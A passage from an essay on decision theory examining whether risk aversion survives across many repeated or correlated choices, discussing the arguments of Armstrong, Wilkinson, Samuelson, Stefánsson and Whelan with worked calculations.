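| 1 | 20 | 147 | −100 |
| 2 | 40 | 208 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 255 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 294 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 329 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 360 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 465 | 200 |
| 99 | 1,980 | 1,462 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,470 | 2,000 |

With two bets, the chance of losing both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median result is one win and one loss, for a gain of $100. As more bets are added, the median changes unevenly because the number of wins must be a whole number, but it stays close to the mean. Armstrong makes the same point with n deals that each cost £q and pay £1 with probability p, where p is greater than q. The median total is within £1 of the mean for any number of deals, and he calculates that the agent gives up less than £1 of expected value in total.

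The table also shows how an agent can follow expected value closely but not exactly. If the agent is offered a hundred of these bets and can take any number of them, it takes 99, because the median for 99 is $100 higher than the median for all hundred. It never has reason to refuse more than two, even if it is offered a million.

### Seat belts and house insurance

The median rule can look absurd when applied to safety. Armstrong's example is the seat belt, with round numbers here in place of his symbols. Suppose each car ride without a belt carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of death, a belt removes the danger at a trivial cost, and the agent will take 30,000 rides in its life. If it never wears a belt, its chance of dying in a car is about 26%. Because this is below one half, the agent survives in the median outcome even without a belt, so under the median rule it should never wear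 one and should avoid the trivial cost.

Armstrong replies that nobody faces only this risk. People also cross roads, choose whether to smoke, and keep away from the edges of tall buildings. If a lifetime contains 200,000 such occasions, each as dangerous as a ride without a belt, an agent that took no precautions would have about an 86% chance of dying from one of them, and its median outcome would be death. To bring its chance of death below one half, the agent must take precautions on about 131,000 occasions. It then acts much more like an agent that maximises the mean, which would take all 200,000 precautions. Its prospects are still much worse, because it accepts a chance of death just under 50%. The rule also doesn't determine whether seat belts are among the precautions it takes.

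Armstrong then considers an agent that also wants to avoid injury. It will accept at most a 50% chance of being injured at all, and since light injuries are far more common than deaths, this limit makes death much rarer. A commenter pointed out that this works only if the same precautions prevent both. In the worse half of its possible lives, the median rule gives the agent no reason to prefer a light injury to death.

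The commenter's broader objection was that the argument treats a life as the sum of each decision's separate effects, whereas real decisions interact. In the commenter's example, losing a house puts the owner in the worse half of outcomes with or without an insurance payout, so house insurance seems worthless under the median rule. Armstrong answered that his argument did not require effects to add up exactly, though he did not know whether interactions would help or harm it.

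The median outcome of many bets approaches the mean when no single stake is large compared with the combined spread of the others. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1% chance of burning down, so that full insurance is worth $3,000 on average. If the rest of the owner's finances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million, an owner who goes by the median would pay up to about $2,960 for insurance. With a standard deviation of only $10,000, the same owner would pay up to about $127. The stakes must also add together, which fails for a risk of death because death cancels whatever the agent would have gained later.

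### From many choices in one life to many instances

A series of bets in one life raises a difficulty that Armstrong's proof does not address. Suppose the agent that subtracts one standard deviation will be offered a hundred standard bets one at a time, seeing each result before the next offer. When it reaches the last bet, its earlier winnings are settled and only one bet remains, so it refuses. At the ninety-ninth bet it foresees that refusal, so it again has only one bet to consider, and it refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier bet, so the agent takes none of the hundred, although it would have preferred to take them all.

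Philosophers who use the long-run argument avoid this by assuming resolute choice, which means following at each step the plan that was best for the whole series. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that a resolute REU agent that takes its future choices into account behaves approximately like an expected-utility maximiser. If so, Buchak's theory cannot justify the everyday caution about small bets that it was meant to explain. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, holds that all but the most risk-averse agents would want to choose the option with the highest expected value throughout a long series of moral decisions. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, regards resolute choice as somewhat controversial and finds many exceptions to the long-run argument even if resolute choice is granted.

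In all these versions, n counts the choices of one person. Other writers have considered counting more widely. Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) proposes ignoring a probability if the event is unlikely to happen even once in all the deals that one could make in a lifetime. It leaves open whether the relevant lifetime is one's own, that of the whole species or "something else". Tomasik imagines a person, alone in the universe, who can press a button once, either to spare one future victim from torture for certain or to take a one in a million chance of sparing two million. Because this person has no long run of choices, Tomasik argues instead that if everyone in such situations followed expected value, more people would be spared in total, and that each chooser should set an example. But he does not argue that one person's choice settles or indicates what the others do.

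Armstrong doesn't take that step explicitly in his posts, but two other texts do. Mauricio's *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal* (2020) describes the chooser as a decision-making algorithm, "wherever this algorithm is implemented", which is very nearly the rule of the logical decision theories. If vast numbers of people run the same algorithm on the same information, the option with the best average result is almost certain to produce the best total. Their outcomes can differ even when the uncertainty comes only from ignorance. For example, an investment in Seoul might go well for half of them and badly for the other half because of differences in their circumstances that none of them has noticed. Wilkinson's paper on evidential decision theory starts from an agent that really is averse to risk and treats its choice as evidence about the choices of others.

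The theorem becomes simpler when n counts instances. Suppose that n instances of one function each face a favourable bet on a separate coin, with the same information, and that each values the total winnings of all n. A single output settles every choice, so the agent can only accept all the bets or none. If K√n is below δnβ, narrowness alone implies that the agent prefers the whole set to a sure gain of (1 − ε)nβ, and so to nothing. The argument no longer needs the ban on loving risk, so it now covers the median rule as well. It also does not require ε to be small, because any sure gain above zero is enough. For the agent that subtracts one standard deviation, ε and δ can both be arbitrarily close to 1, and the requirement for the standard bet becomes √n > 3, or at least ten instances, which is the same threshold that direct calculation gives.

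An agent with many correlated instances also doesn't need resolute choice. Its decision function gives the same output to every instance that faces the same situation, so there is no last bet at which the agent could reconsider. Under Armstrong's theorem, an agent that will face only one such bet in its life is free to refuse it, but that agent may still be choosing for thousands of instances.

Armstrong's theorem again leaves the agent some room to depart from expected value if the instances face different kinds of bet and can tell them apart. The agent then chooses a policy, and it may refuse one kind everywhere as long as that kind contributes only a small share of the total mean. Even with a single kind of bet, whether an agent using the median rule accepts still depends somewhat on the number of instances. With the 40% bet, a group of three or six instances is indifferent between all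 accepting and all refusing, because the median total is zero, while all other groups of two or more accept.

In a 2015 post, Armstrong writes that a median maximiser will pay a trivial cost to reduce the risk of human extinction, since extinction is one more thing that could kill it. He then asks whether a large group of them would together pay a large cost, and says that this "gets into superrationality", the idea that people who reason alike should expect to choose alike, which he had not yet considered. Correlated choices would help such a group, because each member would in effect be deciding whether everyone pays, and so whether the risk falls by a noticeable amount. But the group would still face one risk rather than many independent ones, because humanity either survives or does not. If the chance of extinction is 10% and the payment would halve it, the median outcome is survival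 either way, so a group that considered this risk alone would keep its money.

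## The argument from a very large universe

An agent that accepts a bet because it is choosing for many instances needs those instances to exist. Ten are enough for the standard bet if the agent subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, but a riskier bet could require many thousands. Neither Armstrong's theorem nor the logical decision theories show that any agent has that many. In "Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?", Wilkinson argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain them. His argument uses evidential decision theory and concerns moral choices, such as whom to rescue, rather than private winnings. He concludes that an evidential decision theorist comparing options morally must in practice rank them by expected value, whatever their attitude to risk.

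### From one rescue to many

The argument starts from Wilkinson's claim that the world contains vastly many decision-makers like us, who face choices with similar moral stakes and probabilities. Several leading cosmological theories imply a stronger claim. On the standard versions of the widely accepted flat-lambda model, for example, the universe is infinite in space and time and contains infinitely many copies of every local physical event. Any choice a person faces would then recur infinitely often, down to its details.

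He next claims that one's own choice is evidence about what these other agents choose. The evidence about each agent may be weak, but there are a great many agents. If choosing the riskier of two options makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to choose it too, then on average ten million more of them choose it.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to this kind of reasoning in medical cases such as the smoking lesion. A person who feels the urge to smoke already has the evidence the urge provides, so they learn nothing more about the lesion by lighting the cigarette. Similarly, one might learn about distant agents from one's own desires and learn nothing further from the choice. Wilkinson replies that similar agents resemble each other both in their desires and in how they respond to them, and that people find out how they respond by choosing. This seems right for someone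 who feels pulled towards both options. Two people can feel the same temptation and differ in whether they give in, and a lesion would not explain that difference.

Wilkinson's argument also assumes that good and bad effects count equally wherever and whenever they occur, and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it. The argument does not apply to a person deciding how to invest their savings, because they can ignore what happens to strangers in other galaxies. Wilkinson expects much the same result from theories that rank outcomes by average welfare or give weight to equality, because they rank changes almost as additive theories do when the world already contains a great deal of value. His conclusion is about which option is better, but it also implies what people ought to do in at least some cases, such as when they are helping strangers and no promise,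 special relationship or other duty stands in the way.

These premises imply that an evidential decision theorist should evaluate each option as if it were repeated n times, where n is the number of correlated choosers. If the outcomes are independent and n is large, the reasoning about many bets then favours the option with the higher expected value. Wilkinson argues separately that this conclusion still holds if there is some dependence between outcomes, if some agents' choices are only partly correlated with one's own, or if a minority of agents make choices anti-correlated with one's own. A logical decision theory would count only instances of the same decision procedure, but an infinite universe of the kind he describes would contain infinitely many of those as well.

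### How many rescues it takes

Wilkinson's main example is the earlier choice between saving one life for certain and spinning a roulette wheel for a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. On average, the gamble saves only 1/37 of a life more per attempt than the certain option. This is tiny compared with the gamble's standard deviation of about 6.16 lives, so a cautious agent should need many repetitions before it prefers the gamble.

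He considers two cautious agents. One maximises the expected square root of the total number of lives saved, and the other follows REU with r(p) = p² and utility linear in lives. When each option is repeated 1,000 times, the first agent prefers the gamble but the second does not, although he says that both do.

For the agent with square-root utility, 1,000 certain rescues have a utility of √1,000, or about 31.62, and 1,000 gambles have an expected utility of about 31.90. The agent begins to prefer the gambles at about 360 repetitions.

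The REU agent, as with the standard bet, goes by the average result of the worse of two tries. When there are many gambles, their total approximately follows a bell curve, and for a bell curve the worse of two tries falls below the mean by the standard deviation divided by √π on average. Therefore

REU of n gambles ≈ 1.027n − (6.16/√π) × √n ≈ 1.027n − 3.48√n

The n certain rescues are worth n lives. The gambles are worth more only if n/37 exceeds 3.48√n, which requires n to exceed about 16,500. At 1,000 repetitions, the agent values the gambles at about 917 lives, so it still prefers to save 1,000 people for certain.

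Wilkinson's companion paper on the long run contains a similar slip. It compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101, and Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough for an agent with r(p) = p² to prefer the gamble. This agent actually values 11 gambles at about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe option, and comes to prefer the gamble only at about 321,000 repetitions. The paper's threshold of about 2,540 for square-root utility is correct. Wilkinson released "Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?" as a working paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and listed it as under review in a 2023 CV, so a later version may correct the figure for REU.

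The table compares four agents in the roulette case. The middle columns show how many lives saved for certain each agent would find exactly as good as the gambles.

| Agent's rule | One gamble | 1,000 gambles | Repetitions needed to prefer the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.027 | 1,027 | 1 |
| Expected utility, square root | 0.028 | 1,018 | about 360 |
| REU with r(p) = p², linear utility | 0.028 | 917 | about 16,500 |
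| Mean minus one standard deviation | −5.1 | 832 | about 52,000 |

The agent with square-root utility and the REU agent both value a single gamble at exactly 38/37² of a life, yet the REU agent needs more than forty times as many repetitions. The square-root function gets flatter as the total rises, so a given spread matters less to an agent that expects to save many people. From a few hundred gambles onward, this agent deducts between nine and ten lives from the mean total, whereas the REU agent's deduction keeps growing in proportion to √n. The number of instances needed therefore depends on the kind of caution an agent has, and cannot be inferred from how strongly it dislikes one gamble.

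These agents change their minds long before the gambles are nearly certain to save more people than the safe option. With 1,000 repetitions, that chance is only about 53%, and it takes about 280,000 repetitions to reach 99%.

### Why a finite number is not enough

With a few million fully correlated choosers, every agent in the table would accept the roulette gamble. But for any finite number of choosers, there are agents cautious enough to refuse. An agent that subtracts k standard deviations prefers the gamble only if the number of choosers, n, is greater than (228k)². With a trillion choosers, it still refuses if k is above about 4,400.

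Probably nobody would defend so large a k, but agents with a more ordinary k also refuse a gamble if its advantage is small enough. With a trillion choosers, an agent that subtracts one standard deviation refuses any gamble whose mean advantage is less than a millionth of its standard deviation. When two options have exactly equal means, a risk-averse agent of the kinds Wilkinson considers prefers the safer one for every finite n. Repetition makes no difference to an agent with exponential utility. Wilkinson accepts that the finite version of his argument therefore fails to establish risk neutrality, although it brings many risk-averse agents closer to it.

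An infinite number of choosers is supposed to remove these exceptions, but a result that holds for ever larger finite numbers need not hold for an infinite one. Wilkinson illustrates this with a square one metre on each side. If its width is doubled and its height halved n times, its area remains one square metre for every finite n. If n were infinite, it would be a line with zero height, and its area would not be one square metre. He therefore needs a separate argument for the infinite case.

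### Comparing infinite totals

Infinitely many agents save infinitely many people whether they each save one person for certain or all gamble instead. In ordinary arithmetic the two totals are the same, so neither option seems better. The problem also arises without risk. Bostrom (2011) explains in *Infinite Ethics* that adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite total unchanged, so theories that add up value seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does.

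Wilkinson's solution is a principle called Expansionism, which compares outcomes by adding up value over larger and larger regions of space and time. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* illustrates it with two worlds, each with one dimension of space. In the first, a happy life takes place at every point along an endless line at time 0, and never again. In the second, a happy life takes place at every point along the line at time 1, time 2, and so on forever. Both worlds contain infinitely many happy lives, but the number within a distance r of any chosen point in space and time grows roughly in proportion to r in the first world and to r² in the second, so the second contains more within that distance whenever r is large enough.

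To state the principle exactly, let V₁(x) and V₂(x) be the value at point x in worlds 1 and 2. World 1 is better than world 2 if, for every starting point p, there is some distance beyond which every larger distance r satisfies

sum of V₁(x) − V₂(x) over all points x within distance r of p > 0

The worlds are equally good if, for every starting point, the sum is exactly zero at all large enough distances.

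Let world 1 be the outcome if all the correlated agents gamble and world 2 the outcome if they all choose the certain rescue. An agent whose gamble succeeds saves 37 more people than it would have by playing safe, and an agent whose gamble fails saves one fewer. The difference at each agent's location is therefore +37 with probability 1/37 and −1 otherwise, and its mean is 1/37. As the region grows to include more agents, the sum of these differences goes up and down. Among the first million agents, gambling saves about 27,000 more lives on average, with a standard deviation of about 6,200. Among the first hundred million, it saves about 2.7 million more on average, with a standard deviation of about 62,000.

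By the strong law of large numbers, the average difference per agent converges to its expected value with probability 1. That value is above zero, so with probability 1 the sum eventually becomes positive and stays positive. Under Expansionism, the world where everyone gambles is then better.

This result is stronger than any in the finite case, where the gamble could always turn out worse and an agent could always care enough about that chance to refuse. Here the gamble turns out better with probability 1, so there is no such chance to be averse to. Wilkinson needs only a weak dominance principle, on which an option guaranteed to turn out better is the better option. Expected utility and REU both satisfy it. The rule that subtracts a standard deviation from the mean does not, as its rejection of a free lottery ticket shows, but few people would want to keep their aversion to risk if it meant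 rejecting free lottery tickets.

The appeal to dominance also avoids a problem that Wilkinson (2020) describes in *Infinite aggregation and risk*. Most existing methods for comparing infinite worlds only rank them, without assigning each world a number, so an agent cannot use them to calculate an expected value or an expected utility. If one option is certain to lead to the better world, the agent can choose it without calculating either.

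### Objections to adding up by region

Expansionism has a drawback because it makes the order of addition depend on where people are. A theory can imply that a world becomes better when value increases in every region of space and time, or when every person's share of value increases, but Wilkinson (2020) explains in *Infinite aggregation* that it cannot imply both. He chooses regions, because a theory based on persons leaves many realistic cases incomparable. Someone who thinks that people matter rather than places may make the opposite choice. They may then be unable to compare the world where everyone gambles with the world where everyone plays safe, in which case the infinite version of the argument would give them no reason to gamble.

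Relativity causes a further problem, because observers who move at different speeds measure different distances and durations, and so draw different regions around the same point. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a traveller can visit a planet whose civilisation will last for ever. The visit would make the planet drift very slightly but would not affect anyone's welfare. An observer moving with the undisturbed planet will find that the visit makes the world worse, while one moving with the disturbed planet will find that it makes the world better.

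Wilkinson repairs the principle by measuring distance in a way that all observers agree on. The new regions can be infinitely large, so they could contain infinite value. He avoids this problem by assuming that an agent's options lead to different events only in the agent's causal future, the part of spacetime that a signal from the agent could reach. With a suitable starting point, each region has only a finite overlap with this part.

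An evidential decision theorist cannot rely on that assumption. For such an agent, the outcomes also differ wherever a correlated agent is choosing, including places that no signal from the first agent will ever reach. Wilkinson mentions in a footnote that evidential decision theory may require comparing outcomes with different pasts, but he does not pursue the point there. The repaired principle may therefore be unable to compare the two worlds in the roulette case.

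However, the original principle may be good enough for this case. The traveller's visit causes disagreement because it changes where valuable events occur. In the roulette case, the same agents choose in the same places whichever option they take. An observer at a different speed would add up their results in a different order, but the strong law applies to that order too. So an observer at any given speed would find, with probability 1, that the world where everyone gambles is better.

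### When the means are equal

Suppose the choice is between saving one life for certain and an even chance of saving two. Each gamble then saves one person more or one person fewer than the safe option, with equal probability. As the region expands, the sum of these differences follows a random walk with no drift. Such a walk changes sign infinitely often, so neither world stays ahead and Expansionism ranks neither as better. They are not equally good either, because the sum does not settle at zero. Wilkinson concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable.

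A risk-neutral agent regards these two options as equally good, so the result is weaker than risk neutrality, though compatible with it. A risk-averse agent could choose the safer option without contradicting Expansionism, but only when the two expected values are exactly equal. If the chance of saving two people rises from 50% to 50.01%, the gamble becomes certain to lead to the better world, and a preference for safety can no longer affect the choice. In practice, two options rarely have exactly the same expected value, so this exception gives a risk-averse person little freedom.

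### If the universe might be finite

Nobody can be certain that there are infinitely many correlated agents. Let q be the probability that there are. In that case the option with the higher mean turns out infinitely better, but if the number of agents is finite, the safer option may turn out better, though only by a finite amount. The option with the higher mean is therefore no longer certain to turn out better, so the choice can't be made by dominance.

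Most risk-averse agents will still choose it. As a simplified example, suppose that the riskier option gains G if there are infinitely many agents and otherwise loses 1. An REU agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility values this at

−1 + q² × (G + 1)

which is positive if G is greater than 1/q² − 1. Even if q is only 0.001, a gain about a million times as large as the loss is sufficient, and an infinite gain is larger than that.

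Wilkinson identifies two kinds of agent that can still refuse. One follows REU with a risk function that jumps, giving no weight to probabilities below some level. If q is below that level, the agent ignores the infinite case. The other maximises expected utility with a bounded utility function, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed. This agent refuses unless the gain in utility is more than (1 − q)/q times the loss. That multiple is 1 if q is one half, 9 if q is 0.1, and 999 if q is 0.001.

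Wilkinson thinks a reasonable person should assign quite a high probability, perhaps more than one half, to the existence of infinitely many correlated agents, because many accepted cosmological theories imply that they exist. An agent that still refuses must think that a substantial chance of an infinite gain is worth less than a chance of a finite one, and he says such an agent would reach bizarre conclusions in other cases. At the end of the paper he makes the stronger claim that even a probability of 0.01 or 0.001 is sufficient. This is harder to accept, because if many lives are at stake locally, an agent may quite reasonably have a utility function on which no gain could matter 999 times as much as losing them.

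Bounded utility may be a more serious problem than Wilkinson allows, even when q is high. Suppose utility rises towards an upper limit as more people are saved. In the infinite case, infinitely many people are saved whichever option the agents choose, so both outcomes may be at or very near the limit. An agent can agree that one outcome is infinitely better in Expansionism's sense and still see almost no difference in utility between them. It would then decide mainly on the finite case, where it may prefer the safer option, even if it thinks that case has only a 10% chance of being real. Wilkinson can reply that this agent gives too little weight to infinite gains. But the agent gives them little weight because further lives add less and less utility, which is also why it is averse to risk in the first place. Someone who found that attitude reasonable before hearing the argument may not find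 its consequences bizarre.

### Giving up a premise

Wilkinson also describes two ways of avoiding his conclusion by rejecting a premise. One is to deny that distant events matter morally nearly as much as nearby ones. The results of other agents' choices would then add little to the comparison, leaving the agent with something close to a single gamble. This position is consistent, but it implies that a stranger's death matters less because it happens far away or far in the future, which Wilkinson thinks is hard to defend.

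Alternatively, a person could insist that their desires, but not their choices, give them evidence about distant agents. Wilkinson considers this hard to justify, for the reason he gives in reply to Ahmed. It would also have to be true of nearly all the other agents, because a choice that gives evidence about even a small proportion of an infinite population gives evidence about infinitely many agents.

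Wilkinson concludes that evidential decision theorists who accept neither escape "can say goodbye to risk aversion". He adds that someone who is sure that saving one person for certain is better than taking a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 can run the argument in reverse and conclude that evidential decision theory is false.

The strength of this argument against the theory depends on why that person is confident. Most people who prefer the certain rescue are presumably imagining a single rescue, in which the gamble will almost certainly save nobody. If the premises are true, an evidential decision theorist is instead choosing between two policies for an enormous number of rescues, and the policy of gambling is certain, or nearly certain, to save more people. A person can have a firm intuition about the single rescue and none about the choice between policies. The reverse argument has more force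 for someone who thinks the other rescues are irrelevant to this one, but that person already disagrees with evidential decision theory.

Giving up evidential decision theory would not be enough to preserve risk aversion either. Wilkinson notes that uncertainty about the rest of the world is a further reason for risk neutrality. Consider a causal decision theorist who cares about the total number of lives saved anywhere, and who values a prospect at its mean minus one standard deviation. This agent treats everyone else's choices as fixed but does not know how they will turn out. If the total already has a standard deviation of S, an independent roulette gamble increases it to √(S² + 38), which for large S is an increase of about 19/S. The gamble adds 1/37 of a life to the mean, so the agent accepts it whenever S is above about 700 lives. An agent that cares about everyone in a large universe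 is uncertain about far more lives than that. To keep preferring the certain rescue, it would have to consider only the difference it makes itself, rather than the total.

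## The case that risk aversion survives

An agent that cares about distant rescues can have reason to refuse a favourable bet even if it has enough correlated instances, or enough uncertainty about everyone else, to make a single gamble look small. It may have preferences that lead it to refuse such bets however many it is offered, or the bets may tend to win and lose together, so that taking more of them removes little of the risk.

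### Samuelson's colleague

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam defined a coward as someone who refuses to bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. Samuelson recalled this remark when he offered the standard bet to his lunch companions. The colleague said he refused one toss because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but asked for a hundred because he was almost sure to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, since a hundred bets lose money only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer, and Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of that at about 1 in 2,300.

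Samuelson still considered the answer a fallacy, because the colleague also claimed to maximise expected utility. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse any number of independent bets if it would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it might have at the start of any toss. For a hundred standard bets, these levels range from $9,900 below its present wealth to $19,800 above.

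To see why, let W be the agent's wealth after n − 1 bets, which is uncertain at the start, and let X be the result of the nth bet.

1. The agent would refuse the bet at any particular wealth w in the range, so E[u(w + X)] < u(w).
2. X is independent of W, so this inequality holds whatever the first n − 1 bets produce. Averaging over the possible values of W gives E[u(W + X)] < E[u(W)].
3. Accepting n bets is therefore worse than accepting n − 1. By the same reasoning n − 1 bets are worse than n − 2, and so on down to none.

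Samuelson's informal version of the argument begins with the first bet. He treats accepting it as unwise, with the other bets still to be decided. Buchak objects that an agent may have a good reason to accept the first bet if it expects more to follow. Stefánsson answers by working backwards from the last bet.

### Exponential utility

The exponential function is the standard example of a utility function that meets Samuelson's condition at every level of wealth. Write it as u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion to risk. (This a is 1/c in the earlier notation.) Refusing has a utility of −1, and one standard bet has an expected utility of −M, where

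M = ½e^(−200a) + ½e^(100a)

The agent refuses if M is greater than 1. With y = e^(100a), that condition becomes y³ − 2y² + 1 > 0, or (y − 1)(y² − y − 1) > 0. Since y is greater than 1, the condition holds when y exceeds (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618, which means a exceeds about 0.0048.

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the expected utility of n independent bets is −Mⁿ. If M is above 1, Mⁿ is also above 1 and grows with n. The agent therefore refuses the bets however many are offered, and each further bet makes the offer worse.

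The agent's choice depends on events much rarer than an ordinary loss, so it seems strange given how unlikely a hundred bets are to lose money. At a = 0.01, about 99% of Mⁿ for a hundred bets comes from results in which the agent loses at least 90 tosses, which have a combined chance of about 1 in 65 quadrillion.

Zhao fairly describes such agents as "extraordinarily risk-averse". Even an agent whose a is just above 0.0048 would pay $5,000 to remove a 1 in 20 billion chance of losing $10,000. An agent with a smaller a would not do this, but it would accept the standard bet. It would still refuse bets at higher stakes, in any number, and would be just as extremely cautious about correspondingly larger losses. An agent with exponential utility can refuse favourable bets in any number without inconsistency, but few people could accept the other implications.

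Samuelson thought his colleague really wanted to divide the risk and should have asked for a hundred tosses at $2 against $1, which have the same total mean as one standard bet but a tenth of its standard deviation. The exponential agent with a = 0.01 values one standard bet at about minus $35.50 but these hundred small bets at about $49. Its utility function is almost straight over a small enough range, so it accepts almost any small favourable bet. A hundred copies who each take the full bet and care about the total are adding risks. They would be dividing them only if each copy cared about just a share of the total.

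### When caution depends on wealth

Samuelson warned in a footnote against extending his theorem too far. An agent that would refuse one bet today might still do well to accept a long series, if it would accept single bets once it was richer and if losses were not infinitely bad. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) gives conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser will accept a long enough series. The main condition, as Zhao states it, is that utility falls more slowly than any exponential function as losses grow. The chance of a heavy overall loss shrinks exponentially with the number of bets, so for such an agent the likely gain eventually outweighs the possible loss.

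In "Can risk aversion survive the long run?", Wilkinson offers a simpler condition. Absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), measures how sharply utility curves at a given level of wealth, and is constant for exponential utility. Wilkinson claims that if it strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth, then for any two options with unequal means, the agent will prefer the one with the higher mean once each is repeated often enough.

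That claim is too broad. Consider the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x) − e^(−0.02x)

The agent's absolute risk aversion falls from nearly 0.02 when it is poor to nearly 0.01 when it is rich. Both figures are above 0.0048, so each term makes the standard bet unacceptable at every level of wealth. By Samuelson's theorem, the agent refuses any number of these bets. The theorem requires only that the agent would refuse a single bet throughout the range of wealth. Wilkinson is therefore mistaken in remarking that it assumes constant absolute risk aversion, which this agent does not have.

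An agent that would accept one bet may refuse several. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, studies agents who become less risk-averse as they get richer and who cannot go into debt. With utility −1/W, where W is total wealth, an agent needs $401 to accept one standard bet, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. An agent with $420 therefore accepts one bet but refuses two. If two instances of this agent shared the $420, and one decision settled both bets, the correlation between their choices would make them refuse a bet that either would accept alone.

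This effect is strongest when the bets could ruin the agent. Whelan considers someone with $10,001 and a utility function from the same family, −W^(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution. Such an agent refuses a single standard bet only if γ is above about 48, but refuses a hundred if γ is above about 8.5. It refuses the hundred almost entirely because of the chance, less than one in 10³⁰, of losing every toss and ending up with $1. Economists' estimates of γ are well below 8.5, so the example provides little support for ordinary caution. But it shows that more instances need not bring a cautious agent closer to maximizing expected value, even if all their bets are independent.

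### How a cautious agent escapes the theorem

The agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean would refuse a single standard bet at every level of wealth, as Samuelson's condition requires, but it accepts a set of ten. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent because the proof fails at step 2, where it averages over the possible results of the earlier bets.

Suppose the agent has accepted nine bets and is considering a tenth. If it knew how the nine had turned out, the tenth would add $50 to the mean and $150 to the standard deviation, and the agent would refuse it whatever the results were. But before any toss, a tenth bet adds only about $24 to the standard deviation of the total, so the agent prefers ten bets to nine. Its preference can change in this way because standard deviations do not average over outcomes as expected utilities do.

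This agent violates a condition that Stefánsson calls Event-Wise Dominance. The condition applies when the possibilities are divided into events, such as the possible results of the first nine tosses. If the agent prefers one option given each event, it must prefer that option overall. Stefánsson shows that the theorem needs only this condition, transitivity, and the colleague's refusal of single bets. He also argues that people who think risk aversion can be rational should reject Event-Wise Dominance. The agent does have a reason to want the tenth bet, because ten bets turn out better than nine in the fully described outcomes where the tenth coin lands the right way. A weaker condition, which requires a preference for one option only if it is at least as good in every fully described outcome and better in some, does not support the theorem.

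Event-Wise Dominance is closely related to the independence axiom, and theories such as REU give up both. Defenders of risk aversion therefore face an awkward choice. An agent that keeps the axiom can refuse any number of these bets, but only with a utility function that has extreme consequences elsewhere. An agent that gives it up can be cautious about a single bet more sensibly, but that kind of caution diminishes over a large number of independent bets.

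### Exceptions to the long run

How far repetition weakens risk aversion is disputed. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma concludes that REU comes close to expected utility over a lifetime of small bets, but this depends on the agent considering all its choices together. If the agent may group them as it likes, for instance refusing standard bets two at a time but accepting them three at a time, the theory permits almost any pattern of behaviour and no longer describes a steady attitude to risk. Zhao grants that the long-run argument about moral choices may fail near the end of a life or when one decision matters more than all the rest together.

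Wilkinson, defending risk aversion, thinks these exceptions are too important to set aside. One concerns large stakes. Suppose the agent that subtracts one standard deviation will take 10,000 standard bets in its life, with a total standard deviation of $15,000, and now faces a single bet at s times the usual stakes. Adding it raises the mean by 50s dollars. The agent accepts if

√(15,000² + (150s)²) − 15,000 < 50s

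which holds only when s is below 75. It would therefore risk up to $7,500 to win $15,000 but would refuse anything larger at the same odds. To accept a bet at a thousand times the usual stakes, it would need about 1.8 million other bets. Political leaders and philanthropists do sometimes face decisions that dwarf everything else they will ever decide. Wilkinson argues that these are the cases a moral theory most needs to get right, and that nobody rejects utilitarianism or Kantianism because the two agree about everyday life.

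Another exception comes near the end of a life, when an agent that has not committed to a lifelong plan can become more cautious as it has fewer gambles left, much as investors move to safer assets before retirement.

Neither exception preserves risk aversion for an agent with many instances. If a thousand instances each face the same enormous bet on separate coins, the agent that subtracts one standard deviation accepts those bets just as it accepts small ones. An instance making its last choice also settles the choice of every other instance in that position. Under logical decision theory, the agent also lacks the freedom that worries Thoma, because its decision settles a thousand bets and it cannot choose to consider them two at a time.

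Wilkinson's other exceptions, which also limit the finite version of his argument from a large universe, do carry over. One is that a sufficiently extreme attitude to risk can withstand any given number of bets, and he uses it to make a positive case. If people's choices belong to long series, and they want to remain mildly cautious in each choice, they need a stronger aversion to risk than the one-off examples suggest. He says the attitudes required are not so extreme at all.

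That may be true of gambles with a very small advantage, but not of the standard bet when there are many instances. To refuse 10,000 standard bets, an agent that subtracts k standard deviations needs a k of at least 33⅓. Such an agent would pay to avoid a free ticket with a 99.9% chance of winning $100. An REU agent with r(p) = pᵐ values a gamble at the average worst result of m tries. To refuse 10,000 standard bets, it would need an m with more than 240 digits. An agent that wanted to keep refusing would also have to become more risk-averse each time it learned of more instances.

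### Bets that win and lose together

A much more ordinary agent can refuse any number of bets if their outcomes are correlated. Suppose that n instances each face a standard bet, and that the correlation between the outcomes of any two bets is ρ. This is 0 for separate coins and 1 for a single coin. Each of the n bets contributes 150² to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes 150²ρ. Dividing the total's standard deviation by n gives

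standard deviation per instance = 150 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term under the root disappears and the standard deviation per instance tends to 150√ρ, while the mean per instance stays at 50. The agent that subtracts one standard deviation can accept only if 150√ρ is below 50, so ρ must be below 1/9. If ρ is 1/9 or more, the agent refuses however many instances there are.

| Correlation between outcomes | Standard deviation per instance, many instances | Value per instance, many instances | Instances needed to accept |
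|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 34 | 16 | 16 |
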